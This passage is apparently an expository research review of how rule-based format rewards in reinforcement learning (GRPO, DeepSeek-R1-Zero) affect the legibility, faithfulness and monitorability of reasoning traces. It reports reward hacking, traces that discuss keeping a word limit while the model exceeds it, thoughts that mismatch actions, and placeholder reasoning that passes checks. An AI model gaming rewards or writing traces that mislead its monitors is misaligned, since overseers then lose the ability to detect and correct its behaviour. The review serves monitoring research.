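# Side effects of rule-based format rewards on the legibility of reasoning traces

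## Reasoning traces, rule-based rewards and what makes a trace readable

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. For a competition mathematics problem, it can run to thousands of words and include a restatement of the question, a first attempt, a correction, a second attempt and a result. Developers train models to write such traces mainly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

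The scoring procedure is often a short computer program. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly released language model, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward when it can verify the answer and nothing when it cannot.

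Many developers also have the program check the form of the output, and reward the model for putting tags in the right places, putting the answer in the right slot, keeping within length limits or writing in a single language. These format rewards take almost no compute, but they can change the trace. This matters because people and programs read traces to catch misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when models exploit flaws in their reward functions, their traces often show it in plain phrases such as "Let's hack".

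In pre-deployment tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that several of the properties that this kind of oversight depends on are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue as models grow more intelligent. It points to better base models, some architecture changes, reinforcement learning and training on model-written data. Format rules are at most a small part of this list, but it is hard to say how small without looking at what they do during training.

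### The reward behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a nearly minimal example of the method. DeepSeek started from a base model trained only to predict text and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company skipped this stage because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

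That left a prompt template and a reward. The template describes a conversation in which "the assistant first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the user the answer. It asks for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. DeepSeek deliberately put nothing in it about the content of the reasoning, so as to observe how the reasoning would develop without guidance. The reward was a sum of two parts with the same weight:

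$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward, $R_{\text{acc}}$, depends on whether the final answer is correct. For mathematics, a program compares the answer with a reference and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. The format reward, $R_{\text{format}}$, rewards the model for putting its reasoning inside the designated tags. DeepSeek wanted this because a clearly marked trace is easier to interpret and analyse. The accuracy reward also includes a small format rule, since the model has to put a mathematical answer in a specified place, such as a box, for the checker to find it. Neither reward depends on what the model writes between the reasoning tags.

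DeepSeek preferred rules to learned reward models mainly because of reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. Its researchers had seen this happen with neural reward models in large-scale training. Reward models also need retraining, which takes computing power and complicates training. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the company used a reward model to judge helpfulness. It limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because it found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

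R1-Zero was rewarded for accuracy, and its score on the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew steadily longer, but they were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek tentatively attributed the switching to the languages in the base model's training data.

### From a score to a training pressure

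A reward does nothing until an algorithm turns it into a change in the model. R1-Zero used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become a standard choice for RLVR. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network to predict how much reward an output will earn. GRPO does without that network and compares outputs with one another:

1. The model writes a group of outputs for the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
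2. The rules score each output.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

The result is the output's advantage. For an output $i$ with reward $r_i$, in a group whose rewards have mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s_r$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

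The update then makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. Training limits this change by restricting how much a single update can gain from shifting an output's probability, and by penalising distance from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep R1-Zero's prose close to that of its starting model for long.

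Suppose the accuracy and format rewards are each worth 1, and a group has four outputs: one correct with tags, one correct without tags, one wrong with tags, and one wrong without tags. Their total rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With equal weights, a correct answer without tags gets the same advantage as a wrong answer with them.

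If all the outputs carry the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to every score, and subtracting the mean removes it. A rule that the model always satisfies therefore has no effect on training until an output breaks it.

The effect is different on hard questions. If all 16 outputs in a group are wrong and one lacks its tags, only the format reward distinguishes them. The output without tags gets an advantage of about −3.9, and each of the others gets about +0.26. Cutting the format reward to a tenth would not change these figures, because dividing by the standard deviation scales them back up. A format reward of any size can therefore set the direction of training on questions the model cannot yet solve. Some variants avoid this. For example, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) uses one that subtracts the mean but does not divide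 by the standard deviation, so a small reward keeps a small effect.

GRPO also assigns one advantage to the whole output and applies it equally to every token (a word or word fragment), whether the token belongs to the decisive step of a proof, a detour in another language or the final answer. It therefore reinforces an odd habit that happens to occur in successful traces as much as the reasoning that made them succeed.

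### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

A "readable" trace could be one that a reader can follow, one that accurately describes how the model got its answer, or one that lets an overseer catch misbehaviour. Traces have some of these properties but not others often enough that each property needs its own name.

Legibility is how well a reader, human or machine, can follow the trace. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade it from 0 to 4. Gibberish scores 0, as does a trace written wholly in a different language from the prompt. A mix of languages scores 2, and text that is easy to follow and entirely in the prompt's language scores 4. The language condition is based on the assumption that the first person to check a trace is the user who wrote the prompt. The legibility grade ignores whether the reasoning is correct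 or relevant to the answer. A separate grade, coverage, measures whether the trace contains the steps a person would need to reach the same output. A trace in an unfamiliar language can score 0 for legibility and still get full marks for coverage once someone translates it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace states what led the model to its answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, define a step in the trace as faithful if the network's internal activity encodes the step's content and this encoding helps cause the output. Emmons and colleagues point out that researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly because they cannot yet fully interpret that internal activity as reasoning. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as adding a hint to the question and checking whether the trace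 mentions it, or editing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

Monitorability is how well a monitor (a person or model that looks for unwanted behaviour) can tell what a model is doing from its trace, its actions or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it broadly, to include outputs and any other available evidence. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues stress that it depends both on how informative the model's outputs are and how much the monitor can extract from them. They give the example of a faithful output in French, which is useless to a monitor that knows no French.

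Conversely, a trace can read well and still mislead. For example, a multiple-choice question might include the note "a professor thinks the answer is C", and the model might write a clear derivation that ends at C and never mentions the note. If the model would have chosen B without the note, the trace is legible but unfaithful, and a monitor looking for undue deference would find no sign of it in the trace.

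Yan and Hewitt produced something similar by training. They asked models to write within a word limit but rewarded them for going over it. The trained models wrote up to three times the permitted length, yet in their traces they still discussed, in clear English, how to stay within the limit. Such a trace would score well on legibility but gave almost no warning that the model would exceed the limit.

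Li and colleagues gave open-weight models 200 tasks on security flaws in computer code. In one model, they found a direction in the internal activity associated with naming a vulnerability and removed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that naming the vulnerability plays a part in producing the answer, though Li and colleagues do not offer it as proof of faithfulness. A jury of three language models then judged the same model's analyses, with access to the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. The jury's verdicts were exactly right 42% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have scored 53%. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause a memory overflow, which two human reviewers rejected as technically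 wrong. The two humans agreed with each other moderately well across the whole set, so the low score was at least partly due to the jury.

Guan and colleagues conclude that overseers don't need proof of faithfulness and should test directly whether a monitor catches what it needs to catch. This only partly solves the problem of judging format rules, because a rule that keeps a trace in English may make it more legible without changing its faithfulness, and overseers could not tell from the monitor's score alone which property had changed.

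R1-Zero's reward does not depend on any of these properties, but Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces are legible anyway. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all leading models, can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before they produce a token, so a long calculation has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. And because the models first learned from human writing, they tend to use that text much as people do. The need for working memory keeps some information in the trace but does not guarantee that anyone can read it, since a model could in principle give its words private meanings. Legibility therefore depends on the habit learned from human writing, which reinforcement learning can weaken.

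### What a rule can check

A rule can only act on features that a program can compute. In practice there are four such features, and a rule based on any of them will accept some traces that its designer would not have wanted.

| Feature | What the program does | What can also earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | Looks for the opening and closing tags in the right order | Empty phrases between correct tags |
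| Answer slot | Reads the box or answer tags and compares the content with a reference | A correct answer after a derivation that does not support it |
| Length | Counts the tokens and compares the total with a limit or target | Repetition, or the omission of needed steps |
| Language | Computes the share of words in the target language | Fluent nonsense in that language |

Developers commonly combine several of these rewards. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts, gives a format reward of 1 if the output passes every check and 0 otherwise. It gives the full length reward when the length is between a lower and an upper threshold. Answers in words must match exactly, but numbers are allowed a small tolerance. It also rewards reasoning that stays close to reference explanations.

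*Fundus-R1* (2026), on a model that reads photographs of the back of the eye, explains why a developer might want such an addition. An earlier system in the same field summed two yes-or-no rewards, one for the answer and one for the format, and so ignored the quality of the trace. *Fundus-R1* therefore uses a language model to grade the reasoning. This fills the gap but requires a learned judge, which DeepSeek had set out to avoid, and this judge has an accuracy of 0.79.

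### Three routes to a side effect

Korbak and colleagues list several ways training might make traces less useful to a monitor. Three apply to rule-based rewards: direct reward, unpenalised drift and spillover. The remedy depends on which one is occurring.

In direct reward, the rule itself rewards the unwanted trait. For example, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models with a reward for the number of tokens in the trace, as a comparison for another method. On MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, the model padded its traces with a copy of the program that it then gave as its answer. The longer traces showed the monitor the code, but this only duplicated what was already in the output.

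Direct reward can also shape behavior by making some actions riskier than others. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about long videos by requesting selected frames. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped requesting frames, although the format rule did not mention using fewer. A malformed request would forfeit the format reward, so guessing immediately in the correct format was safer. The designers were able to drop the format reward because a malformed request already ended the attempt, and with it any chance of the accuracy reward.

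In unpenalised drift, the format rule neither rewards nor penalises the trait. The accuracy reward either favours the trait or reinforces it because it happens to occur alongside correct answers. Language mixing in R1-Zero may be an example, since the tag rule gives the same reward to English, Chinese, or both in one sentence. If drift is the cause, removing the format rule will not help, and the developer would have to add a rule or change the data.

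Research on the usual accuracy and format rewards suggests that reasoning traces do not drift in a fixed direction. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models with only these rewards and varied the subject matter of the training data. On average, monitorability rose within the first 300 steps whatever the data. It then slipped below its early peak in the runs on mathematics alone but kept rising in the runs on a broad mixture. Both kinds of reward were the same in every run, so the format reward alone cannot explain the difference.

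Spillover occurs when a reward computed only from the final answer also changes the trace. The same network generates both with largely the same weights, so an update that alters one can alter the other. GRPO also applies the answer's advantage to the trace's tokens. In Yan and Hewitt's programming task, the reward depended only on the submitted code and was given for programs that passed some tests and failed others. In some runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code", leaving no reasoning for a monitor to examine.

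The routes are hard to tell apart in practice. That collapse may be spillover, but it may equally be drift if the model did not need a long trace to earn its reward and nothing penalised a short one. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports sharp falls in monitor accuracy on mathematics and formal-proof tasks under the task reward alone. This shows that traces can become less informative even when no reward pushes a model to evade its monitor, though the route is again unclear.

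Developers seldom separate the three routes in published runs, because they usually change several things at once. Between R1-Zero and R1, DeepSeek added rewritten example traces, a reward for staying in one language and further rounds of fine-tuning. It also tested the language reward by itself, which is unusual. A proper test of a format rule needs two runs with the same base model and data, one with the rule and one without, and someone to examine the traces.

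*STVG-R1* (2026), a paper on a model that locates objects in videos, reports that removing only the format reward left the training curves nearly identical. Its researchers explain that the base model could already produce the tags, which fits how GRPO works, since a reward that every output receives cancels out. However, they compare only training curves, and two runs with the same curve can produce traces that read quite differently.

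## Rewards for tags and answer format

The format reward made very little difference to STVG-R1, but it can matter a great deal for a model that often breaks the format. Its effect depends on what the checking program looks for and how the result affects the score.

### How a program checks the format

Suppose a problem has the answer 1/2. A program typically turns the model's output into a score in four steps:

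1. It compares the output with a pattern: an opening reasoning tag, some text, a closing reasoning tag, and more text. If the pattern allows the text between the tags to be empty, a model can pass without writing any reasoning.
2. It finds the answer, which in mathematics is usually inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a result. If the output has several boxes, the program commonly takes the last one. It also has to pair up the braces. A program that stopped at the first closing brace would read `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` as `\frac{1` and mark a correct answer wrong.
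3. It compares the answer with the reference. Software for this purpose accepts 0.5 in place of 1/2, and $y + x$ in place of $x + y$.
4. It combines the format result and the accuracy result into one reward.

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) compare ways of training only a small part of a model's weights. To assign the accuracy reward, their program deletes the tags and then looks for the last box, so a box in the middle of the reasoning counts if no other box follows it. An output can therefore earn this reward with no usable boundary between its reasoning and its answer.

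In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a much stricter check. They train models to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown, given some premises. Each output must argue for all three verdicts in a fixed order and then give one final answer. A missing, duplicated, misplaced or unreadable field reduces the format reward to zero. The format check covers only structure, so the three arguments can contradict one another and still pass. A separate consistency reward covers contradictions.

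### Adding, gating and partial credit

Developers combine format and accuracy rewards in three main ways. They can add the two rewards, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. They can use the format as a gate, so that a correct answer earns nothing unless the format is right. Or they can give partial credit, with a small reward for a wrong answer in the right format. A harsher version of the gate gives a negative reward to any output that breaks the format, even if the answer is correct. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a penalty of −1.

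The choice of scheme changes which outputs training reinforces. The table below shows the advantage of each of the four outputs from the earlier GRPO example under the four schemes. Partial credit is 0.1, and a correct answer in the right format always earns 1 for accuracy.

| Output | Added (rewards 2, 1, 1, 0) | Gate (1, 0, 0, 0) | Partial credit (1, 0, 0.1, 0) | Penalty (1, −1, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
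| Correct, with tags | +1.41 | +1.73 | +1.72 | +1.51 |
| Correct, no tags | 0 | −0.58 | −0.65 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, with tags | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, no tags | −1.41 | −0.58 | −0.65 | −0.90 |

Adding the rewards is the mildest scheme for a model that can solve problems but has not learned the format, because it does not discourage correct answers that lack tags. The other three schemes do, and the penalty also reinforces wrong answers that have tags.

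Suppose none of the four outputs solves the problem, but three have their tags. With added rewards, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each tagged output gets an advantage of +0.58 and the untagged one gets −1.73. The +0.58 also reinforces whatever mistake led to the wrong answer. Partial credit and the −1 penalty give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Only the gate gives every output an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

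### Weightings in use

R1-Zero's equal weights remain a common starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the second reinforcement-learning stage for R1, R1-Zero's successor, also added a format reward to the reward model's score on general tasks. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) follows DeepSeek in giving 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise. On tasks with a checkable answer, the accuracy reward is also all-or-nothing. On open-ended tasks, a reward model gives a score from −5 to 5, so the same format reward equals only a tenth of that range. Chen and colleagues use separate coefficients for the answer and the format, which lets them change the balance without changing either check.

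Kazakov and Javat cap the format bonus below the accuracy reward so that the model cannot profit more from following the template than from being right. A correct answer earns 1.0. The format terms are as follows:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output has a closing reasoning tag | +0.375 |
| Some text follows the reasoning block | +0.375 |
| The reasoning block is empty | −0.6 |
| Tags are missing or unclosed | −0.3 |
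| Lines repeat beyond a set threshold | −0.5 |
| The model writes an imaginary user's next message | −0.75 |

The bonus is capped at 0.75, but the cap does not apply to penalties. A correct output that never closes its reasoning block earns 1.0 for accuracy, misses both bonuses and loses 0.3, for a total of 0.7. With these weights, a wrong answer in perfect format scores slightly higher, at 0.75.

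Like Yan and Hewitt, Kazakov and Javat do not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the format reward matters. In a group of four with no correct answers, three perfectly formatted outputs would each get +0.26, and one with an unclosed block would get −0.79. If all four were perfectly formatted and only one was correct, the correct one would get +0.75. One unclosed tag can therefore have about as strong an effect as one correct answer, even with the cap.

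### How long the pressure lasts

An added format reward cancels out once every output in a group passes the format check. A gate also has no effect at that point, because it leaves the accuracy reward unchanged. If a model learns its tags quickly, most of the pressure from the format check therefore comes early in training.

The pressure fades gradually, because a single violation in a group restores it. If each output has a 1% chance of breaking the format, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain at least one violation, compared with 1.6% if the chance is 0.1%. Violations become rarer during training, but where the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, each one can have as large an effect late in training as at the start.

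It therefore matters which outputs still break the format once a model has mostly learned it, and long ones are likely candidates. As Lyu (2026) points out in *Same Answer, New Box*, an output cut off by the token limit has no final box. It may also lack a closing tag. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cite research in which models had more trouble keeping to a format as their reasoning grew longer. If violations are concentrated in long outputs, a tag rule will also tend to shorten traces, even though length is not part of the rule.

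### Answers without reasoning

*FrameThinker*, the video model that stopped requesting frames, is the clearest example of a format reward that discouraged reasoning. In each turn, the model writes a thought inside one pair of tags and an action inside another, such as a request for the frames between two points in the video. Its designers had already fine-tuned it on 2,392 examples to teach it the syntax, but it still began guessing immediately early in training.

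A format reward can make guessing more rewarding than looking at the video. Suppose the accuracy and format rewards are each worth 1, and any malformed action reduces the total reward to zero. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and always has the correct format, so it earns 1.25 on average. Suppose that looking at the video takes three requests, each with a 90% chance of being well formed, and that the model then answers correctly 60% of the time. It completes all three requests 73% of the time, so it earns about 0.73 × 1.6 = 1.17. Without the format reward, looking at the video would earn more, about 0.44 compared with 0.25 for guessing.

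*FrameThinker*'s ablation study, which compares versions of the training with parts removed, measured how often the model used its actions, not how legible its traces were. The study is still relevant to monitoring, since a model that answers at once leaves little reasoning to inspect. Other experiments in the paper affected the text more directly. Rewarding the model for each action regardless of the outcome led it to repeat the same simple action in a loop, and its reasoning collapsed into meaningless repetition. A reward for taking more turns led to a similar collapse.

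Rewarding actions only when the final answer was correct prevented the collapse but left a subtler fault, in which the model sometimes decided in its thought to examine one part of the video and then requested a different part. A person reading only the thoughts would have been misled about what the model had looked at. The designers added a rule that checks whether each action matches the thought before it and gives the whole output zero if it does not. This rule also improved accuracy, and unlike a tag check, it tests something relevant to faithfulness.

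Empty reasoning blocks are a simpler shortcut, and Kazakov and Javat list them among the forms of degeneration their penalties are meant to prevent. Under their weights, an output with an empty block and some text after it still receives a format reward of 0.15, compared with 0.75 for one with reasoning. If the answer is correct, the total rewards are 1.15 and 1.75.

However, the penalty applies only to empty blocks, so a block containing only the word "Okay" earns the full 0.75. A minimum length would prevent this, but the model could then add filler to reach it. The penalty also does not show how often models leave the block empty, since designers may add such a rule as a precaution. A fair estimate would require counting empty and near-empty blocks in two runs that differ only in the penalty.

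### Rigid formats and weak base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* is the most direct test of a strict answer-format rule. Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models of different sizes and families on about 8,000 math problems each. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no format reward. For two models, they also tried the −1 penalty for outputs without a boxed answer.

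Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was the weaker of the two. Before training, it solved 13.6% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and often failed to follow formatting instructions. With the penalty, its outputs quickly grew longer, its accuracy did not improve, and training eventually collapsed. The standard recipe raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 10.6% to 22.0%.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of exploration. A weak model's correct solutions often lack the box, and the penalty discourages the whole output, including the correct reasoning. The advantages in the table fit this explanation. Under the penalty, a correct answer without the required format gets −0.90, while a wrong answer with it gets +0.30. The model can raise its score by learning to box its answers long before it gets better at mathematics.

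Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B already solved 64.6% of MATH-500 and mostly used the box from the start, so the penalty should have cancelled out in most groups. Early in training it did no visible harm, but later accuracy fell and the traces became much shorter. The remaining violations may have been mostly long outputs that ran out of space before reaching the box, in which case the penalty worked as a length penalty. The experiment did not test this explanation, which would require checking which outputs lacked a box.

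Both results concern accuracy and length. Zeng and colleagues did not grade how readable the traces were with and without the penalty. Dropping the format reward did not guarantee readable traces either. Mistral-7B-v0.1, trained with the standard recipe and no format reward, produced many outputs that ran to the length limit. The researchers read these outputs and found incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

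Other groups have also found that a separate format reward is unnecessary when the base model can follow the prompt. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) takes the answer from between two answer tags and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The tags act as a gate, because an answer outside them earns nothing. The base model was already highly likely to produce the right format, and it soon learned to do so consistently. The researchers add that more complicated rewards were unnecessary and could leave room for reward hacking.

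A gate works less well on problems that the model almost never solves, because it gives no signal there. After training on very hard mathematics problems, Kazakov and Javat's best version of Llama 3.1 8B answered only 3.9% correctly. At that rate, if all the problems were equally hard for the model, about 73% of groups of eight outputs would contain no correct answer. In those groups, only the format terms could separate one output from another. All their main runs used the same reward, so they cannot show whether the format terms helped or hindered Llama.

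### Rewarding the box alone

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, without an accuracy reward. The model received a reward of 1 for any output that contained a non-empty box, whatever was in it. After 300 training steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 13.8 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers gave a gain of 29.1 points, and rewarding outputs at random gave 21.4.

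Python code also became more common in the traces, rising from 325 of 500 solutions before training to 466 after 150 steps of the format reward, although the rule did not mention code. The model switched to code on 152 of the 175 problems it had first attempted in prose, and its accuracy on those 152 rose from 23.7% to 78.3%. To test whether the code was responsible, Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any output containing the word "python". The format reward then no longer improved accuracy.

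Shao and colleagues counted code because it predicted accuracy, but the count is also relevant to readability. Many readers can follow a short Python program at least as easily as a paragraph of algebra. However, the model could not run code, so it wrote both the program and its supposed output. In one published example, the trace contains a distance calculation and the line "output: 10.816653826391969", followed by the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. A reader might reasonably assume that the decimal came from running the program, but the model predicted it token by token.

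The effect depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. One version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but it was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. The format reward alone made it less accurate, but it gained 8.9 points when Shao and colleagues combined that reward with a ban on Python. A rule about boxed answers can therefore reinforce good or bad habits that the base model already has.

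In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much a GRPO update can gain from changing a token's probability. They show that clipping can strengthen behaviour that was already likely, even when the reward carries no information. Unlike a random reward, the format reward carries some information, at least until every output has a box. Most of the shift to code happened within the first 15 steps, which is consistent with a pressure that is strong early and then fades.

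Other researchers dispute how much of the accuracy gain is real:

- Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, compared their trained models with baselines that were too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary on a chip company's research blog, lists the format reward's gain as 16.4 points as claimed and about zero after adjustment.
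- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that the prompt template lowers the base model's starting score. Much of the apparent gain then consists of the model adapting to the template, and its accuracy ends up close to what the base model achieves without one.
- *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward programs, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text. Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. This suggests that Qwen had seen many of the problems before. The review considers the question open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

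*VeriLogic* reports a control experiment in which random rewards also improved a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues trained it on logic problems with either their usual answer and format reward or random numbers as the reward. Average accuracy rose from 90.0% to 92.7% with the real reward and to 91.9% with the random one, so most of the gain from that stage of training did not depend on what the reward measured.

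This dispute is about accuracy. The number of solutions written in Python rose from 325 to 466 whether or not the format reward taught the model any mathematics, and a better accuracy baseline would not change that count.

### When the answer only moves

Training can also raise a model's score by changing where it puts its answer. On a question about average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended its output with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning, it put the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but a program that reads only boxes would count only the second.

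Lyu measured how much of the reported gain from training came from answer format, comparing four base models of about seven billion parameters with their trained successors. The tests were multiple-choice questions on subjects outside the training data. With answer-reading programs copied from public code, the average gain was 22.5 points. With a program that accepted answers either in a box or in the text, the gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points. The change in format therefore accounted for 82% of the reported gain. Language models that independently read the full outputs put the share at 77%.

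Of the outputs with a readable answer, 26.6% from the base models and 58.3% from the trained models contained a box. Three of the four trained models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, whose standard recipe has no format reward. These models presumably learned to box their answers because the program that checked the answers had to find them. An accuracy reward can therefore teach a format without a separate reward for it.

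The result does not hold for every model or test. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. On ordinary math problems, the base and trained models both already boxed nearly all their answers, and programs that read only the box gave almost the same gains as Lyu's. The finding is also about measurement. Moving an answer into a box makes it easier to find and does not make the reasoning before it harder to read.

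### Why developers keep the tags

The main argument for tags is that other parts of training and oversight rely on a clear boundary between the reasoning and the answer. Without a reliable marker, neither a person nor a program can consistently tell the two apart. For example, a last paragraph that begins "So the result is" could belong to either. A monitor that reads only the trace might miss part of it, and an application that hides the reasoning from users might show them some of it by mistake.

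DeepSeek relied on the boundary between reasoning and answer when it trained R1. Its helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, so that style preferences would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Its safety reward model scored the whole output, including the reasoning. A program must be able to find the boundary before developers can score the summary alone or apply a rule to the trace alone, such as a reward for staying in one language.

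*VeriLogic* illustrates what can happen when the boundaries are wrong. Chen and colleagues gave each of the three arguments its own advantage and applied it only to that argument's tokens, which brought average accuracy to 93.7%. When they swapped the advantages of the argument that the statement was true and the argument that it was false, accuracy fell to 72.8%. Assigning the advantages to random stretches of text gave 86.9%. These figures measure accuracy rather than legibility, but they show how much a method can depend on correctly identifying the parts of an output.

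Developers also have some reason to keep checking the format after the model has learned it. Tu and colleagues warn that training for long reasoning can make models worse at following instructions about form. They recommend that developers either reward format or instruction-following during training, or test instruction-following separately. Separate testing would detect the problem without putting any pressure on the trace.

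Developers can also teach the format before reinforcement learning begins by fine-tuning the model on worked examples, but this has drawbacks too. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short solutions and then trained it with their usual reward. The model started from a higher score but reached a lower maximum than one trained directly from the base model. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, it also checked its work and listed alternatives less often late in training. The examples were short, so part of the loss may come from imitating brief solutions rather than from learning a format. Developers who want to avoid a format reward would probably do better with examples that contain the kind of long reasoning they want from the finished model.

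## Traces that follow the template without doing the work

A rule that checks for tags can confirm that a trace is present, but not that the answer depends on it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Llama 3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, using a prompt template with the placeholder "reasoning process here" between the reasoning tags. By the end of training, the model's trace consisted of that placeholder. This output would pass most tag checks, as would a block that contains only the word "Okay".

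In cases that are harder to spot, a trace might contain a restatement of the question, a plan and an announced check, but end with an answer that the model would have given without them. A reader cannot tell this from the text alone, so researchers alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

### Testing whether a trace matters

There are four common tests:

- Researchers cut the trace off partway and make the model answer at once. If it already gives its final answer after a tenth of the text, it probably did not need the rest.
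- They change a number or a conclusion in one step and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that step.
- They shuffle the steps without rewording them.
- They give the trace to a second model, without the question, and see what answer it reaches.

Cutting, changing or shuffling the text of a reasoning trace shows whether the model uses it. Giving the trace to a second model shows whether the trace contains enough for another reader to follow.

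None of these tests fully measures faithfulness. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, stress that altering a step tests only whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text reflects the model's internal computation. A model might solve a problem internally and also describe its method correctly, in which case the trace would be accurate even though the answer did not depend on it.

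The tests can also miss steps that matter. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that when a single step was intervened on, the model could often recover the answer from the others, because traces repeat themselves. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) allows for this by measuring a step's effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small random changes to the numbers in them. It calls steps with little effect on the answer "decorative".

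### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues define two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is based on cutting the trace. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to its own answer after reading the question and the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and let $p_T$ be the probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

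JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the answer or anything else. JS is 0 when the probabilities are equal and at most 1 when using base-2 logarithms.

Suppose the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second half. The divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is about 0.53, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 from the start and reaches 0.95 only at the end, CIR is less than 0.01. CIR therefore depends on when the answer is settled. If the model found the answer in the first tenth of the trace and spent the rest checking it, CIR would be only about 0.05, even if that first tenth was essential.

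Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) uses a second model, GPT-4o-mini, as a verifier. A program first deletes the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word. The verifier then uses the trace to answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive measure, since a trace can pass with steps missing. A trace can also pass if the verifier reaches the same wrong answer both times.

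### Training on the answer alone

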